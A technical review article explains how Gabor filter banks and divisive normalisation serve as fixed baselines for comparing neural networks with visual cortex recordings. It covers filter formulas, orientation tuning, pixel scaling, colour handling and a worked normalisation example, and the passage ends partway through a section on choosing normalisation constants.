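# Gabor and divisive-normalisation models as baselines for scoring neural networks' visual representations

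## What a fixed vision model is and what it is compared with

A fixed vision model turns an image into a list of numbers using rules set in advance. Its filters come from theory or published measurements of neurons, not from training on the task or the brain data at hand. The best-known example is a bank of Gabor filters, each a sinusoidal grating under a Gaussian envelope, followed by divisive normalisation, which divides each filter's response by the pooled response of other filters plus a constant. Neuroscientists developed these models in the 1980s and 1990s to describe primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive visual input. Researchers now also use them as baselines, scoring them by the same procedure as a trained neural network and comparing the results.

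Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, used the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, a network trained to name the objects in photographs, to predict brain-scanner responses in early visual cortex (V1 and the areas next to it). The data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a set of recordings from people looking at photographs. The layer did about as well as a program that an AI agent had written for the purpose, whose predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.443. That number is hard to judge by itself, because noise in the recordings makes a perfect score impossible and almost anything computed from an image will predict visual cortex to some extent. The best of seven classical models, scored in the same way, reached 0.400, so the layer's lead over hand-designed features is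 small. In ventral visual cortex, further along the visual pathway, a later AlexNet layer scored 0.391 and the best classical model 0.256, so the network's lead is much larger there, although its own score is lower.

### Cells, voxels and recordings

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual scene in which a stimulus can change its response. In the mid-twentieth century, Hubel and Wiesel recorded from V1 in cats and found two main types of cell. A simple cell responds to a bar of light or dark at one place and one orientation, and responds less as the bar turns away from that orientation. A complex cell also prefers one orientation but responds just as strongly to the bar at several nearby positions. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that a complex cell probably collects input from several simple cells with slightly different preferred positions. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural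 Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, traces the design of modern vision networks back to these findings.

The classical model represents a simple cell in V1 as one Gabor filter with its negative responses set to zero. It represents a complex cell as two Gabor filters a quarter-cycle apart, combined into an energy response. According to *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images in primary visual cortex*, many V1 neurons are neither simple nor complex, and the classical models often fail to predict how those neurons respond to natural images.

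Recordings are made mainly with electrodes, which pick up the spikes of single neurons, or with microscopes that image calcium signals from far more cells. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) lowered a 32-channel electrode array into the V1 of two awake macaques, showed each image for 60 milliseconds and counted spikes from 40 to 100 milliseconds after it appeared. They isolated 262 neurons and kept the 166 in which the image accounted for at least 15% of the response variance. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* reports calcium recordings from 29,608 V1 neurons in six mice.

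Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual method in humans, measures blood oxygenation in voxels, small blocks of tissue (1.8 millimetres across in the NSD data). Each voxel holds a very large number of neurons, so fMRI does not resolve single cells. Researchers reduce the slow blood signal to one number per voxel and image. *Encoding and decoding V1 fMRI responses to natural images with sparse nonparametric models* (2011), for example, uses 1,331 voxels from one person's V1. A voxel sums the activity of cells with many preferred positions and orientations, so much of the fine detail cancels and the signal depends heavily on the amount of contrast in the voxel's part of the scene. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (Leutenegger, 2026) reports that the overall size of the V1 response to an image follows the image's contrast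 energy. This probably makes very simple contrast measures stronger competitors on fMRI data than on single-neuron recordings.

### Layers, units and the two kinds of score

A convolutional network slides a small filter over every position in the image, producing a grid of responses called a channel, or feature map. Each layer has many channels and sets negative values to zero, and some layers also keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Lindsay likens the filtering to simple cells and taking the maximum to complex cells. Each layer filters the output of the one before it, so units (single channels) deeper in the network respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

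The layer that best matches V1 is not always the first. Cadena and colleagues found that the fifth of the sixteen convolutional layers in the network VGG-19 predicted 51.6% of the variance that any model could have explained, compared with 31% for the first. A Gabor bank can be described as a one-layer network in which each filter is a unit whose weights come from a formula. The scoring procedure needs only a table of numbers with a row for each image and a column for each unit, which either kind of model can produce.

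One family of scores measures brain-likeness. An encoding model is a regression that predicts recorded brain responses from a vision model's features, and researchers test it on images not used to fit it. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which requires no fitting, tabulates how differently the vision model responds to the two images in each pair, does the same for the brain, and correlates the two tables. Other scores in this family compare the vision model's units with published properties of neurons, such as how sharply they prefer one orientation.

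Interpretability scores, the other family, measure how well a person or an automated judge can tell what a unit responds to. Mehta and colleagues ran a related test on a whole model. A language model described their 865-line program in 185 words, and four fresh sessions rebuilt the program from the description alone. Averaged over visual areas, the rebuilt programs scored 0.451 and the original 0.488, while normalised Gabor features alone scored 0.430 on the same data. The rebuilds therefore came close to the original's score but recovered only 37% of its gain over the Gabor baseline.

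### Four jobs for a baseline

A baseline is most often used as a minimum score for a network to beat. If the network scores higher, its features capture something about these responses that the baseline's features, fitted with the same regression, do not. If it scores lower, there is no evidence that its training helps explain this area. Neither result establishes whether the two models compute similar things. Cadena and colleagues found that network features predicted macaque V1 better than wavelet-based models did, and concluded that features learned for object recognition explain V1 better than all previous filter-bank theories.

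That conclusion depends on the filter bank's settings, because a badly tuned bank can make every network compared with it look better. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, tested two Gabor banks on a different set of macaque V1 recordings. One used Cadena and colleagues' settings and explained 0.296 of the variance. The other used settings taken from published measurements of V1 cells and explained 0.375, more than any network with standard training in the study.

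A baseline can also represent a rival explanation. *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex* reports how similar the neural responses to different images are in an area near the end of the object-recognition pathway. Because these similarities might already be present in V1, the study ran the same images through a standard V1 model, Gabor filters with divisive normalisation and 96 output units. If a V1 model reproduces the pattern of similarities, the pattern is not evidence of anything special to the later area. A failure rules out only that version of the V1 explanation, not a better V1 model or any other alternative.

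The baseline can serve as a control for low-level image content, with its contribution removed from the comparison between network and brain. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) reports a V1 RSA score of 0.053 for a network with random weights. Luminance alone, a single number per image, scored 0.054, and removing it from both the network's table and the brain's halved the network's score to 0.026. The choice of control matters a great deal. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) removes pixel-by-pixel similarity instead, and its networks' V1 scores fall by only 0.002 to 0.005. Pixel similarity depends on where each bright and dark patch lies, so it is a poor substitute for overall brightness.

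When a score drops under such a control, part of the model's likeness to the brain came from a property that a trivial model also has. That likeness may still be genuine, since V1 does respond to luminance and contrast. If some of the score remains, the model captures more than the removed property. Mehta and colleagues used normalised Gabor features as this kind of control when they tested whether their rebuilt programs computed the same thing as the original. The rebuilds' predictions correlated with the original's at 0.86 to 0.88, but an AlexNet layer's predictions also reached 0.81 because all the models share a large Gabor-like component. Regressing out that component separated them much more clearly, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.69 for the rebuilds and 0.50 for the AlexNet layer.

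The remaining use of a fixed model is as a positive control, to test the scoring procedure. Researchers choose a Gabor filter's orientation and spatial frequency, so an automated judge that reports the wrong orientation has failed on a case with a known answer. There is then little reason to trust its judgements of learned units. Brain-likeness scores can be checked in the same way. If a researcher simulates voxels from a Gabor bank, that Gabor bank should score highest. Passing the check supports using the procedure on cases that resemble the control, but it is not yet evidence about any network.

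Negative controls work on the same principle. Leutenegger assigned a network's features to the wrong images, which destroys any real relation to the brain. The expected correlation in the analysis plan was near zero, but the measured values were between −0.078 and −0.074. Without a signal, the regression predicts the average of its training images, and pooling those predictions across the parts of the data produces a negative correlation. The control showed that the score for no signal is below zero on this scale, which a reader needs to know before judging a model that scores 0.02.

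### The other reference models

Gabor and normalisation models are among several baselines that a network can be compared with. Each baseline keeps certain properties of the image or of the visual system, and any properties the network shares with it cannot explain the difference between their scores.

| Reference | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The image itself | Any computation on it |
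| Luminance and contrast | Brightness and its local variation | Orientation and spatial frequency |
| Gabor filters | Orientation, spatial frequency, position | Interaction between filters |
| Gabor filters with divisive normalisation | The same, adjusted for surrounding contrast | Curves, corners and objects as such |
| HMAX | Several stages, tolerance to position and scale | Features learned end to end for a task |
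| Texture statistics | Correlations between filter outputs over a region | Where in the region each feature lies |
| Untrained network | The architecture | Anything learned |
| Another brain | What people's visual systems share | Individual differences |

The rows are ordered roughly by complexity, but scores do not have to follow that order. On one fMRI dataset, Leutenegger tested a luminance-and-contrast model with only two feature maps, brightness and local contrast, averaged over a grid of image regions. It scored 0.081 to 0.111 in predicting V1, depending on how fine the grid was. The best network scored 0.064 to 0.088, and the pixel and Gabor models scored between −0.006 and 0.021. If the Gabor model had been the only baseline, the network would have seemed clearly better than low-level vision models.

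HMAX alternates Gabor-like filtering and template matching with taking maxima over position and scale, so it has the layers of a neural network without the training. In a conference abstract, *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity*, Mendki, Srivastava and Soni (2026) compared HMAX with a broad set of recent networks on V1 responses to 515 NSD images. HMAX scored best under RSA and was indistinguishable from the best model when the comparison paired individual units with individual voxels.

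An untrained network differs from its trained counterpart only in learning, so comparing the two isolates what learning contributes. The comparison is more informative when a hand-made model is scored as well. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, scored both a randomly weighted AlexNet and a steerable pyramid, a classical filter bank, with five scales and four orientations. On their macaque V1 recordings, ordinary training raised AlexNet's score only modestly above that of its random version, and the pyramid beat the learned models by a wide margin. Oriented filtering therefore accounts for more of this dataset than either the architecture or the training does.

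Researchers also compare a model's score with a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given the variability of the recordings. They estimate it partly by measuring how well other subjects' responses match those of a subject who was left out. The ceiling can greatly change what a score means. In Leutenegger's data from three subjects, the lower estimate of the RSA ceiling for V1 was 0.051, so a network that scored 0.053 had reached it. Three subjects were too few for a useful upper estimate, so it is unknown how much higher a network could score. On the NSD recordings of eight subjects, the networks reached only 10–15% of the lower estimate.

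### Degrees of "fixed"

Modellers fix filters in three ways. The simplest is to choose the parameters by hand. *Object recognition in primates* (2024) describes a filter bank with wavelengths of 256, 128, 64 and 32 pixels for images 256 pixels wide. Even this method draws on measurement, since the width of the Gaussian envelope is 40% of the wavelength, a value representative of cells in macaque and cat visual cortex.

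A modeller can go one step further and draw the filters' parameters from published distributions. Dapello and colleagues built a bank of 256 simple-cell and 256 complex-cell channels by sampling preferred orientation, spatial frequency, and receptive-field size and shape from earlier V1 measurements. The filters vary as real cells do, and far more than those in the first layer of a standard network. This bank explained 0.375 of the variance. Because its filters were built without any responses from the neurons used for scoring, its advantage over the bank that explained 0.296 came from general knowledge about V1.

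In the third case, a search chooses the filters by how well they predict brain data. The agent that Mehta and colleagues used could not train anything. Over 600 rounds, it wrote every filter as explicit code, received a score for how well the resulting features predicted fMRI responses, and revised the code. Most of the improvement came in the first nine rounds, when the agent arrived at multi-scale Gabor filters with divisive normalisation. The finished program contains about a thousand numerical constants. None was fitted directly to brain data, but the scores determined which versions were kept, and selection over hundreds of rounds can fit a dataset much as training does.

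Such a model counts as fixed only when it is tested on data that the search did not use. The search used LAION-fMRI recordings, so the program is fitted to that dataset but fixed for NSD, where it scored 0.443. Mehta and colleagues also repeated the search on three LAION-fMRI subjects and tested the result on two others, with images that the search had not used. In early visual cortex it scored 0.518, against 0.472 for normalised Gabor filters, so its lead does not depend on fitting to the test subjects' data.

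The readout, the regression from features to responses, is usually fitted in all three cases. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) uses a Gabor bank whose filters have no free parameters, but still fits a weight for each feature at each voxel, using responses to 5,000 images. Given enough features of almost any kind, a regression can predict responses fairly well, so Mehta and colleagues allowed fewer than 10,000 features per program. Yerxa and colleagues measured the effect by limiting how many units the regression could use for each neuron. In V1, the random-weight network came close to the trained one only when the regression could use hundreds of units per neuron.

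## Building a Gabor filter bank

To build a Gabor bank, a modeller has to choose the shape of each filter and the steps that turn the filters' outputs into a table with one row per image. A mistake in either can easily go unnoticed, because the regression still runs and the only symptom may be a low score.

### The formula

A Gabor filter is a small patch of weights. If x and y are distances from the centre of the patch, the weight at each point is

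g(x, y) = exp[−(x′² + γ²y′²) / (2σ²)] · cos(2πf x′ + φ)

with x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ, which are the same coordinates turned through the angle θ. The exponential is the Gaussian envelope and the cosine is the grating. Five parameters define the filter:

- θ is the direction in which the stripes alternate. The stripes themselves run at right angles to it, so θ = 0 gives a filter for vertical edges.
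- f is the spatial frequency, the number of cycles of the grating per degree of visual angle (or per pixel).
- φ is the phase, which sets where the stripes fall under the envelope. At φ = 0 a light stripe sits in the centre (an even filter), and at φ = 90° a border between light and dark does (an odd filter).
- σ is the standard deviation of the envelope across the stripes.
- γ is the aspect ratio. The envelope's standard deviation along the stripes is σ/γ, so γ = 1 gives a circular envelope and a smaller γ gives longer stripes.

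The filter's response at one place is a weighted sum of the pixel values there. Convolution repeats this sum across the image and produces one map of responses per filter.

The even filter also responds to uniform brightness, because its weights do not sum to zero. On a uniform area, its response is exp(−2π²σ²f²) times that of the envelope alone, or 11% when σf is 1/3. *Tutorial on Gabor Filters* corrects this by subtracting a constant from the sinusoid. The correction matters most for fMRI, where brightness alone can match a network's score in V1, so an uncorrected filter could get part of its score from brightness.

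### How sharply a filter prefers one orientation

A Gabor filter's orientation tuning follows from its formula. The tuning curve shows how the filter's response to a grating of its own frequency f changes as the grating turns by an angle Δ from the preferred orientation. The filter's Fourier transform gives its response to gratings of every frequency and direction. If the envelope is circular, this transform is a Gaussian centred on the filter's own grating, with a standard deviation of 1/(2πσ). A mirror-image Gaussian lies on the opposite side of the origin, but it adds very little unless σf is small.

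In the plane of frequencies, the turned grating and the preferred one both lie at distance f from the origin, separated by the angle Δ. The squared distance between them is therefore 2f²(1 − cos Δ). Putting this into the Gaussian gives the response as a fraction of its maximum:

A(Δ) = exp[−4π²σ²f²(1 − cos Δ)]

The response halves when the exponent equals −ln 2, which happens at

cos Δ = 1 − ln 2 / (4π²σ²f²)

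Only the product σf matters here. It is the number of grating cycles that fit into one standard deviation of the envelope.

| σf | Angle at which the response halves | The same for the squared response | Leak from uniform brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 44° | 31° | 29% |
| 1/3 | 33° | 23° | 11% |
| 1/2 | 22° | 15° | 0.7% |
| 3/4 | 14° | 10° | under 0.01% |

The modeller therefore decides how sharp the tuning is by choosing σf, and a bank of Gabor filters does not automatically have V1-like tuning. Cadena and colleagues set the frequency to one, two or three cycles per four standard deviations, which makes σf 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The responses of these filters halve at 44°, 22° and 14° from the preferred orientation. At each filter size, filters with higher frequencies are therefore more sharply tuned.

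Longer stripes also sharpen the tuning. With σf at 1/3, reducing γ from 1 to 0.5 narrows the half-response angle from 33° to about 16°. Cadena and colleagues tried several aspect ratios but found no improvement in prediction, presumably because the extra features made the regression generalise less well, and they used circular envelopes.

The more sharply the filters are tuned to orientation, the more orientations a bank needs. With four orientations, an edge midway between two of them is 22.5° from both. Filters with σf = 1/3 still respond to it at 72% of their maximum, but filters with σf = 3/4 respond at only 18%. Using eight orientations raises that 18% to 65%. The product σf also controls frequency tuning. At σf = 1/2, the response stays above half its maximum between 0.63 and 1.37 times the preferred frequency, which is wide enough for filters an octave (a factor of two) apart to overlap.

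### Degrees and pixels

Measurements of V1 cells are in degrees of visual angle, and one degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. Images are in pixels, so the modeller first has to choose how many pixels make a degree. Cadena and colleagues cut out the central 1.1° of each image and reduced it to 40 × 40 pixels, about 35 pixels per degree. Their filters are 6, 11 and 21 pixels across, or 0.17°, 0.31° and 0.60°, and the bank covers frequencies from about 1.7 to 17.5 cycles per degree.

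Dapello and colleagues sampled the filters in their VOneBlock from published V1 measurements and assumed that a 224-pixel image spans 8°, or 28 pixels per degree. The images in their V1 recordings spanned only 4° and so correspond to 112 pixels. If a modeller enlarged them to 224 pixels, every filter would be tuned an octave too high, so one meant for 4 cycles per degree would respond best to 8.

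Modellers can usually detect a wrong field of view by rescaling the images and checking whether the score rises. Cadena and colleagues ran this check on VGG-19, rescaling its input by factors of 0.67 and 1.5. The best layer shifted towards the one whose receptive fields were the right size for V1, but the original scale gave the best score overall. The same check works for a Gabor bank, as long as the modeller picks the scale using images outside the final test.

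The network's field of view also needs to be justified. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* points out that a filter three pixels wide covers about 9% of the width of a 32-pixel image but 1.3% of a 224-pixel one. Gabor filters defined in cycles per pixel also cover a different fraction of the image at each size, so it is safer to define them in degrees of visual angle and convert them to pixels for each image size.

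The pixel grid can also cause aliasing, because it can represent at most half a cycle per pixel. If software shrinks a photograph without blurring it first, texture finer than this limit appears as false coarse stripes, and the bank responds to a pattern that the subject never saw. Resizing with antialiasing prevents this.

The filters can also come too close to the limit of 0.5 cycles per pixel. The finest setting in Cadena and colleagues' bank, three cycles across 6 pixels, is exactly at it. At that frequency a vertical or horizontal grating alternates between two values from pixel to pixel, and a copy shifted by a quarter-cycle is zero at every pixel, so the pair is left with only one working filter. Leutenegger uses a separate bank to measure contrast energy, with frequencies from 0.05 to 0.40 cycles per pixel and σf = 1/3. Its finest filters should respond at half strength or more up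 to about 0.62 cycles per pixel, which the grid cannot represent, so their real tuning differs from the formula. The VOneBlock avoids the problem by stopping at 5.6 cycles per degree, which is 0.2 cycles per pixel.

Very coarse filters have the opposite problem, because they may not fit in the patch that holds their weights. Leutenegger's patches are 41 pixels wide and reach three standard deviations either side of the centre even for the coarsest filter. The VOneBlock's patches are 25 pixels wide, but its lowest frequencies have periods of more than 50 pixels, so a patch holds less than half a cycle at those frequencies. The envelope fits only if it is narrow.

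Filters near the image border need values from outside the image. Filling that space with zeros puts a strong artificial edge around every image. Leutenegger's contrast-energy bank mirrors the image at the border instead, and Cadena and colleagues' bank computes responses only where the whole filter fits inside the image.

The modeller can catch most of these faults quickly by running synthetic gratings through the finished code. Each filter's response should peak at its intended orientation and frequency, and fall to half that peak at the angle the formula gives.

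### Simple-cell and complex-cell outputs

Convolution produces a signed response r, positive where the image matches the filter's stripes and negative where light and dark are reversed. A simple-cell output keeps only the positive part, max(0, r). A second filter with the opposite phase recovers the negative part.

A complex cell needs a quadrature pair, an even and an odd filter with the same orientation, frequency and envelope. Suppose that a grating of contrast a falls on the pair at phase ψ. Apart from a constant factor, the even filter's response is a cos ψ and the odd filter's is a sin ψ. The energy response is the sum of their squares:

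E = (a cos ψ)² + (a sin ψ)² = a²

The result depends on the amount of contrast at this orientation and frequency, but not on the phase, which is the exact position of the stripes.

Banks differ in what they do with this sum. Cadena and colleagues leave it unchanged, so doubling the contrast quadruples the feature. The VOneBlock halves the sum and takes the square root, which makes the feature proportional to contrast. A logarithm compresses the response further, so that each doubling of contrast adds the same amount. The later regression is linear and cannot undo a square, so this choice can affect the score even when two banks have identical filters. The choice also changes the orientation tuning, because the squared response falls to half its peak at a smaller angle from the preferred orientation than its square root does.

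A linear regression cannot square its inputs, so it cannot compute the energy response from the even and odd responses. Cadena and colleagues therefore give the regression all three response maps, which lets it model simple cells, complex cells and mixtures of the two.

Leaving out the odd filters saves computation but makes the response depend on the position of the stripes. If a grating shifts by a quarter-cycle, the squared response of an even filter can fall from its maximum to zero. A modeller can detect this by moving the images a few pixels and checking whether the features meant to model complex cells change sharply. The position dependence matters much less after averaging over an area several cycles wide, because the squared cosine then averages to one half wherever the stripes lie. Leutenegger's contrast-energy measure, for example, uses only even filters but averages the squared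 responses over all pixels and all 16 filters.

In *Image Reconstruction from Gabor Magnitudes*, Wundrich, von der Malsburg and Würtz (2002) proved that the magnitudes of Gabor responses, without their phases, determine almost any image up to its sign, provided that the filters sample the image densely enough. An image and its negative give the same magnitudes. A bank that keeps few positions, or averages over large areas, probably loses far more information by doing so than by discarding the phase.

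### The wavelet pyramid and the VOneBlock

Modellers either lay a full bank's parameters out on a regular grid or draw them at random from V1 measurements.

The best-known regular design is the Gabor wavelet pyramid that Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008) used in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*. They fitted it to each voxel's responses to 1,750 greyscale photographs and used it to identify which new photograph a person was viewing. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Associations of the Early Retinotopic Cortex with the Lateral Occipital Complex*, built a version for the same data and described its layout in full. The coarsest filters have one cycle across the image and occupy a single position. The next have two cycles and sit on a 2 × 2 grid, and the doubling continues up to 32 cycles on a 32 × 32 grid. This makes 1,365 positions with eight orientations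 at each. Another filter measures overall luminance, bringing the total to 10,921 features.

The grid spacing shrinks in proportion to the filters' wavelength, so neighbouring filters are always one cycle apart. Finer grids hold more filters, and three-quarters of the features belong to the finest scale.

The final step varies between versions. *GaborNet Visual Encoding* describes Kay and colleagues' features as the square root of the energy from quadrature pairs. Zhang and colleagues instead took the logarithm of the magnitude, because a compressive step had improved prediction in earlier work.

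The filters' frequencies in cycles per degree depend on the field of view the pyramid spans. If it spans the full 20° photograph, they range from 0.05 to 1.6 cycles per degree. The fitted voxel that Kay and colleagues illustrate has frequencies from 0.2 to 2.9 cycles per degree, which would match a pyramid spanning about 11°. Using the same cycle counts across the whole photograph would therefore give filters at little more than half the intended frequencies.

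Kay and colleagues also tested which properties of the filters mattered. They compared the full pyramid with a simpler model that kept only the location and size of each voxel's receptive field. They extrapolated that the simpler model's accuracy at picking the right photograph would fall to 10% with about 126,000 candidates, and the full pyramid's with about 3 billion. Spatial frequency contributed more to the full model's accuracy than orientation did. When the number of features in an fMRI filter bank is limited, it is therefore probably better to drop some orientations before dropping scales.

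The VOneBlock, which Dapello and colleagues designed as a front end for object-recognition networks, samples its filter parameters at random. It draws orientations and spatial frequencies from distributions for cells that serve the centre of gaze, and phases uniformly from the full circle. It draws the envelope's widths across and along the stripes, in units of grating cycles, from a joint distribution measured in V1. In these units, the width across the stripes is σf, so the V1 data also set how sharply each filter is tuned.

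The last stage of the VOneBlock adds noise to the simple-cell and complex-cell outputs. Spike counts in V1 vary from trial to trial with a variance roughly equal to their mean, so this stage scales the responses to match the counts in a 25-millisecond window, adds Gaussian noise with that variance, and scales the result back. The average response in such a window is 0.324 spikes, which gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.57, larger than the response. A baseline should run with the noise switched off or average many passes, because otherwise its features will differ each time and its score will suffer.

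A regular grid guarantees that no orientation or scale is missing, and anyone can reproduce it exactly. Random sampling gives realistic proportions of each kind of filter, but it needs many channels to cover all the combinations, and each draw produces a different bank. Repeating the comparison with several draws shows how much the score varies between them.

At the other extreme, two of the 2026 preprints use small banks of four orientations and three frequencies. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* uses energy responses, and Leutenegger's later comparison uses absolute responses.

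| Bank | Orientations | Scales | Phases and output | Colour | Positions kept | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor wavelet pyramid, as built by Zhang and colleagues | 8 | 6 frequencies | Log of the pair's magnitude | Grey only | 1 × 1 to 32 × 32, by scale | 10,921 |
| Cadena and colleagues | 8 | 3 sizes with 3 frequencies each | Even, odd and energy | Grey only | 4 × 4 to 6 × 6, by size | 5,544 |
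| VOneBlock | Sampled from V1 data | Sampled from V1 data | 256 simple and 256 complex channels, with noise | One colour channel per filter | 56 × 56 | 1,605,632 |
| Small bank of Leutenegger | 4 | 3 frequencies | Absolute response | No separate colour filters | Averages over a grid from 1 × 1 to 8 × 8 | 12 per grid cell, at one map per filter |

The small banks run quickly and are hard to overfit. They are a reasonable rough control for oriented contrast, but outperforming a bank that produces 12 numbers per image doesn't show that a network outperforms the Gabor account of V1, which would require a comparison with one of the larger banks.

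### Keeping position

The number of features in a bank depends much more on the number of positions than on the number of filters. Cadena and colleagues' bank has 72 quadrature pairs, and each gives an even, an odd and an energy map, for a total of 216 maps. If the filters moved one pixel at a time, the smallest would fit in 35 × 35 positions, the middle ones in 30 × 30 and the largest in 20 × 20, which would give 181,800 features. Moving them six pixels at a time leaves 6 × 6, 5 × 5 and 4 × 4 positions and reduces the total to 5,544.

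Averaging each map over the whole image would leave only 216 features. Of these, 144 would be averages of signed responses, in which positive and negative values largely cancel. About 72 useful features would remain, one for each combination of filter size, frequency and orientation.

Large steps also undersample the responses of the smallest filters. A signed response changes over a fraction of a cycle, so sampling it every six pixels aliases it when the cycle is only two or three pixels long. The energy map varies more smoothly, on the scale of the envelope, but the smallest filters in this bank only just touch their neighbours, so a small feature that falls between two of them produces a weak response in both. One solution is to space the filters one cycle apart at every scale, as the pyramid does. Another is to average the energy within each grid cell, so that every part of the image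 contributes.

Averaging over the whole image is the more damaging choice for V1. Each voxel or neuron responds to its own part of the scene, but a global average records only how much vertical contrast a photograph contains, not where it is. Leutenegger tested whether layout matters by shuffling the grid cells of a network's features differently for every image, which keeps the values but scrambles their positions. With 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 grids, the intact features predicted V1 better than the shuffled ones in all three subjects, for both a trained and an untrained network. The test covered only one copy of each network.

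If the same shuffle of grid cells does not lower a Gabor bank's score, the regression is not using position, and the grid may be too coarse for the receptive fields in the recording. A finer grid is not always better, because going from 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 quadruples the features without adding images, which makes it easier for the regression to fit noise. A sensible starting point is a grid cell about as wide as the receptive fields, with the final size chosen on validation images.

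### Colour

Kay et al. and Cadena et al. used greyscale images, so their greyscale filter banks lost no information by ignoring colour. With colour photographs, such as those in the Natural Scenes Dataset, comparing a greyscale bank with a network can be unfair because the network receives three colour channels and the bank receives one.

Colour is informative in that dataset even if a voxel is not responding to colour itself. In *The colors of images preferred by individual voxels*, Pennock, Racey and colleagues (2026) averaged the photographs for each voxel, giving more weight to those that produced a stronger response. The averages had distinct colours that formed orderly maps across the visual cortex. Pennock and colleagues treat colour as a marker of other properties that accompany it in natural scenes. A network could therefore outscore a greyscale filter bank by representing colour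 itself or the properties that tend to accompany it.

The simplest check is to convert the photographs to grey before the network processes them. If the network's lead over the bank shrinks, part of that lead depended on colour, though some of the loss may arise because the network was trained on few grey images. A second check, which avoids this problem, is to add colour to the bank and see whether that narrows the gap.

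A Gabor filter bank can handle colour in several ways. The VOneBlock applies each filter to a single channel of the image (red, green or blue). This is easy to implement, but no single filter can then compare the red and green channels to detect a border between red and green of equal brightness. The regression can make the comparison only roughly, because the filters on different channels have different random parameters. *Searching for visual features that explain response variance of face neurons in inferior temporal cortex* preprocesses each image by applying Gabor filters at four orientations to a grey version and adding three separate colour maps. This separation is useful for a baseline because the modeller can score the bank with and without the colour maps to see how much they add.

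## Adding divisive normalisation

The energy response of a Gabor pair grows without limit as contrast rises, and it does not depend on any other filter. The firing of a V1 neuron instead levels off at high contrast, and adding a second pattern that would not drive the neuron by itself can weaken its response to the first. The regression adds weighted features and cannot divide one by another, so the modeller has to build normalisation into the features.

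David Heeger proposed the standard equation for divisive normalisation in 1992. According to *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, he aimed to explain responses in cat V1 that linear models had missed. *The statistics of how natural images drive the responses of neurons* says the original motive was the limited range of neurons' responses, and credits Albrecht and Geisler as well as Heeger. In *Normalization as a canonical neural computation* (2011), Carandini and Heeger proposed that the brain repeats the operation across many regions and senses.

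### The equation

The normalised response of filter l is

R_l = y_lⁿ / (σⁿ + Σ_k w_kl y_kⁿ)

Here y_l is the drive of filter l, its output before normalisation. The drive cannot be negative, so it is either a rectified simple-cell output or the magnitude of a quadrature pair. The sum runs over the filters in the pool, which usually includes filter l.

- n is the exponent. It sets how steeply the response rises at low contrast and how far strong filters stand out from weak ones. If one filter's drive is twice another's and they share a denominator, its response is twice as large at n = 1 and four times as large at n = 2.
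- σ is the semi-saturation constant. It prevents division by zero on a blank image. It is also the drive at which a filter reaches half its maximum response, if that filter is the only active one in the pool and has a weight of 1.
- w_kl is the weight with which filter k suppresses filter l. In a uniform pool all the weights are equal.

In a uniform pool every filter has the same denominator, so division removes much of the overall contrast but leaves the ratios between filters unchanged. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* compares this to normalising the length of a vector while keeping its direction, which here is the pattern across orientations. The paper also treats normalisation as a computation that several biological mechanisms could carry out. A high score for a normalised bank is therefore not evidence for any particular circuit.

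The energy response from the previous section is already a squared magnitude, so when n = 2 it can replace yⁿ in the equation directly. Squaring it again would make the exponent 4.

### A worked example

This example uses two filters at the same position, one for vertical and one for horizontal gratings. Each filter is scaled so that its drive equals the contrast of a grating at its own orientation, and its drive is zero for the other orientation. Both filters have a weight of 1 in the pool, with n = 2 and σ = 0.2. The table shows the vertical filter's response to a vertical grating, first alone and then with a horizontal grating (a mask) of contrast 0.4 on top.

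| Contrast of the vertical grating | Squared drive, no normalisation | Normalised response | Normalised response with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

The unnormalised response grows 64-fold from the lowest contrast to the highest, while the normalised response grows less than fivefold. This levelling off is called saturation. *3. Normalization*, a Columbia University web page, notes that some cortical cells show it at contrasts of 10–20%, so σ = 0.2 is a reasonable example value.

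The horizontal mask reproduces cross-orientation inhibition, even though it does not drive the vertical filter on its own. At a contrast of 0.2, the mask lowers the response from 0.50 to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16) = 0.17. This has the same effect as raising σ from 0.2 to 0.45, so the mask suppresses weak gratings much more than strong ones.

Surround suppression, in which a cell responds less when a pattern spreads beyond its receptive field, requires a pool that includes filters at other positions. Suppose the pool also includes the vertical filters at neighbouring positions, with a total weight of 1. A vertical grating of contrast 0.4 that covers only the central position gives a response of 0.80. Enlarging the grating to cover the neighbouring positions adds another 0.16 to the denominator and lowers the response to 0.44.

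### Choosing the pool and the constants

The constant σ is in the same units as the drive, so its effect depends on how the modeller scales the filters. If the pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every drive in the example is 255 times larger. A grating of 1% contrast then produces 99% of the maximum response, and the features barely vary with contrast. If the drives are far too small, σ dominates the denominator and the normalisation has almost no effect.

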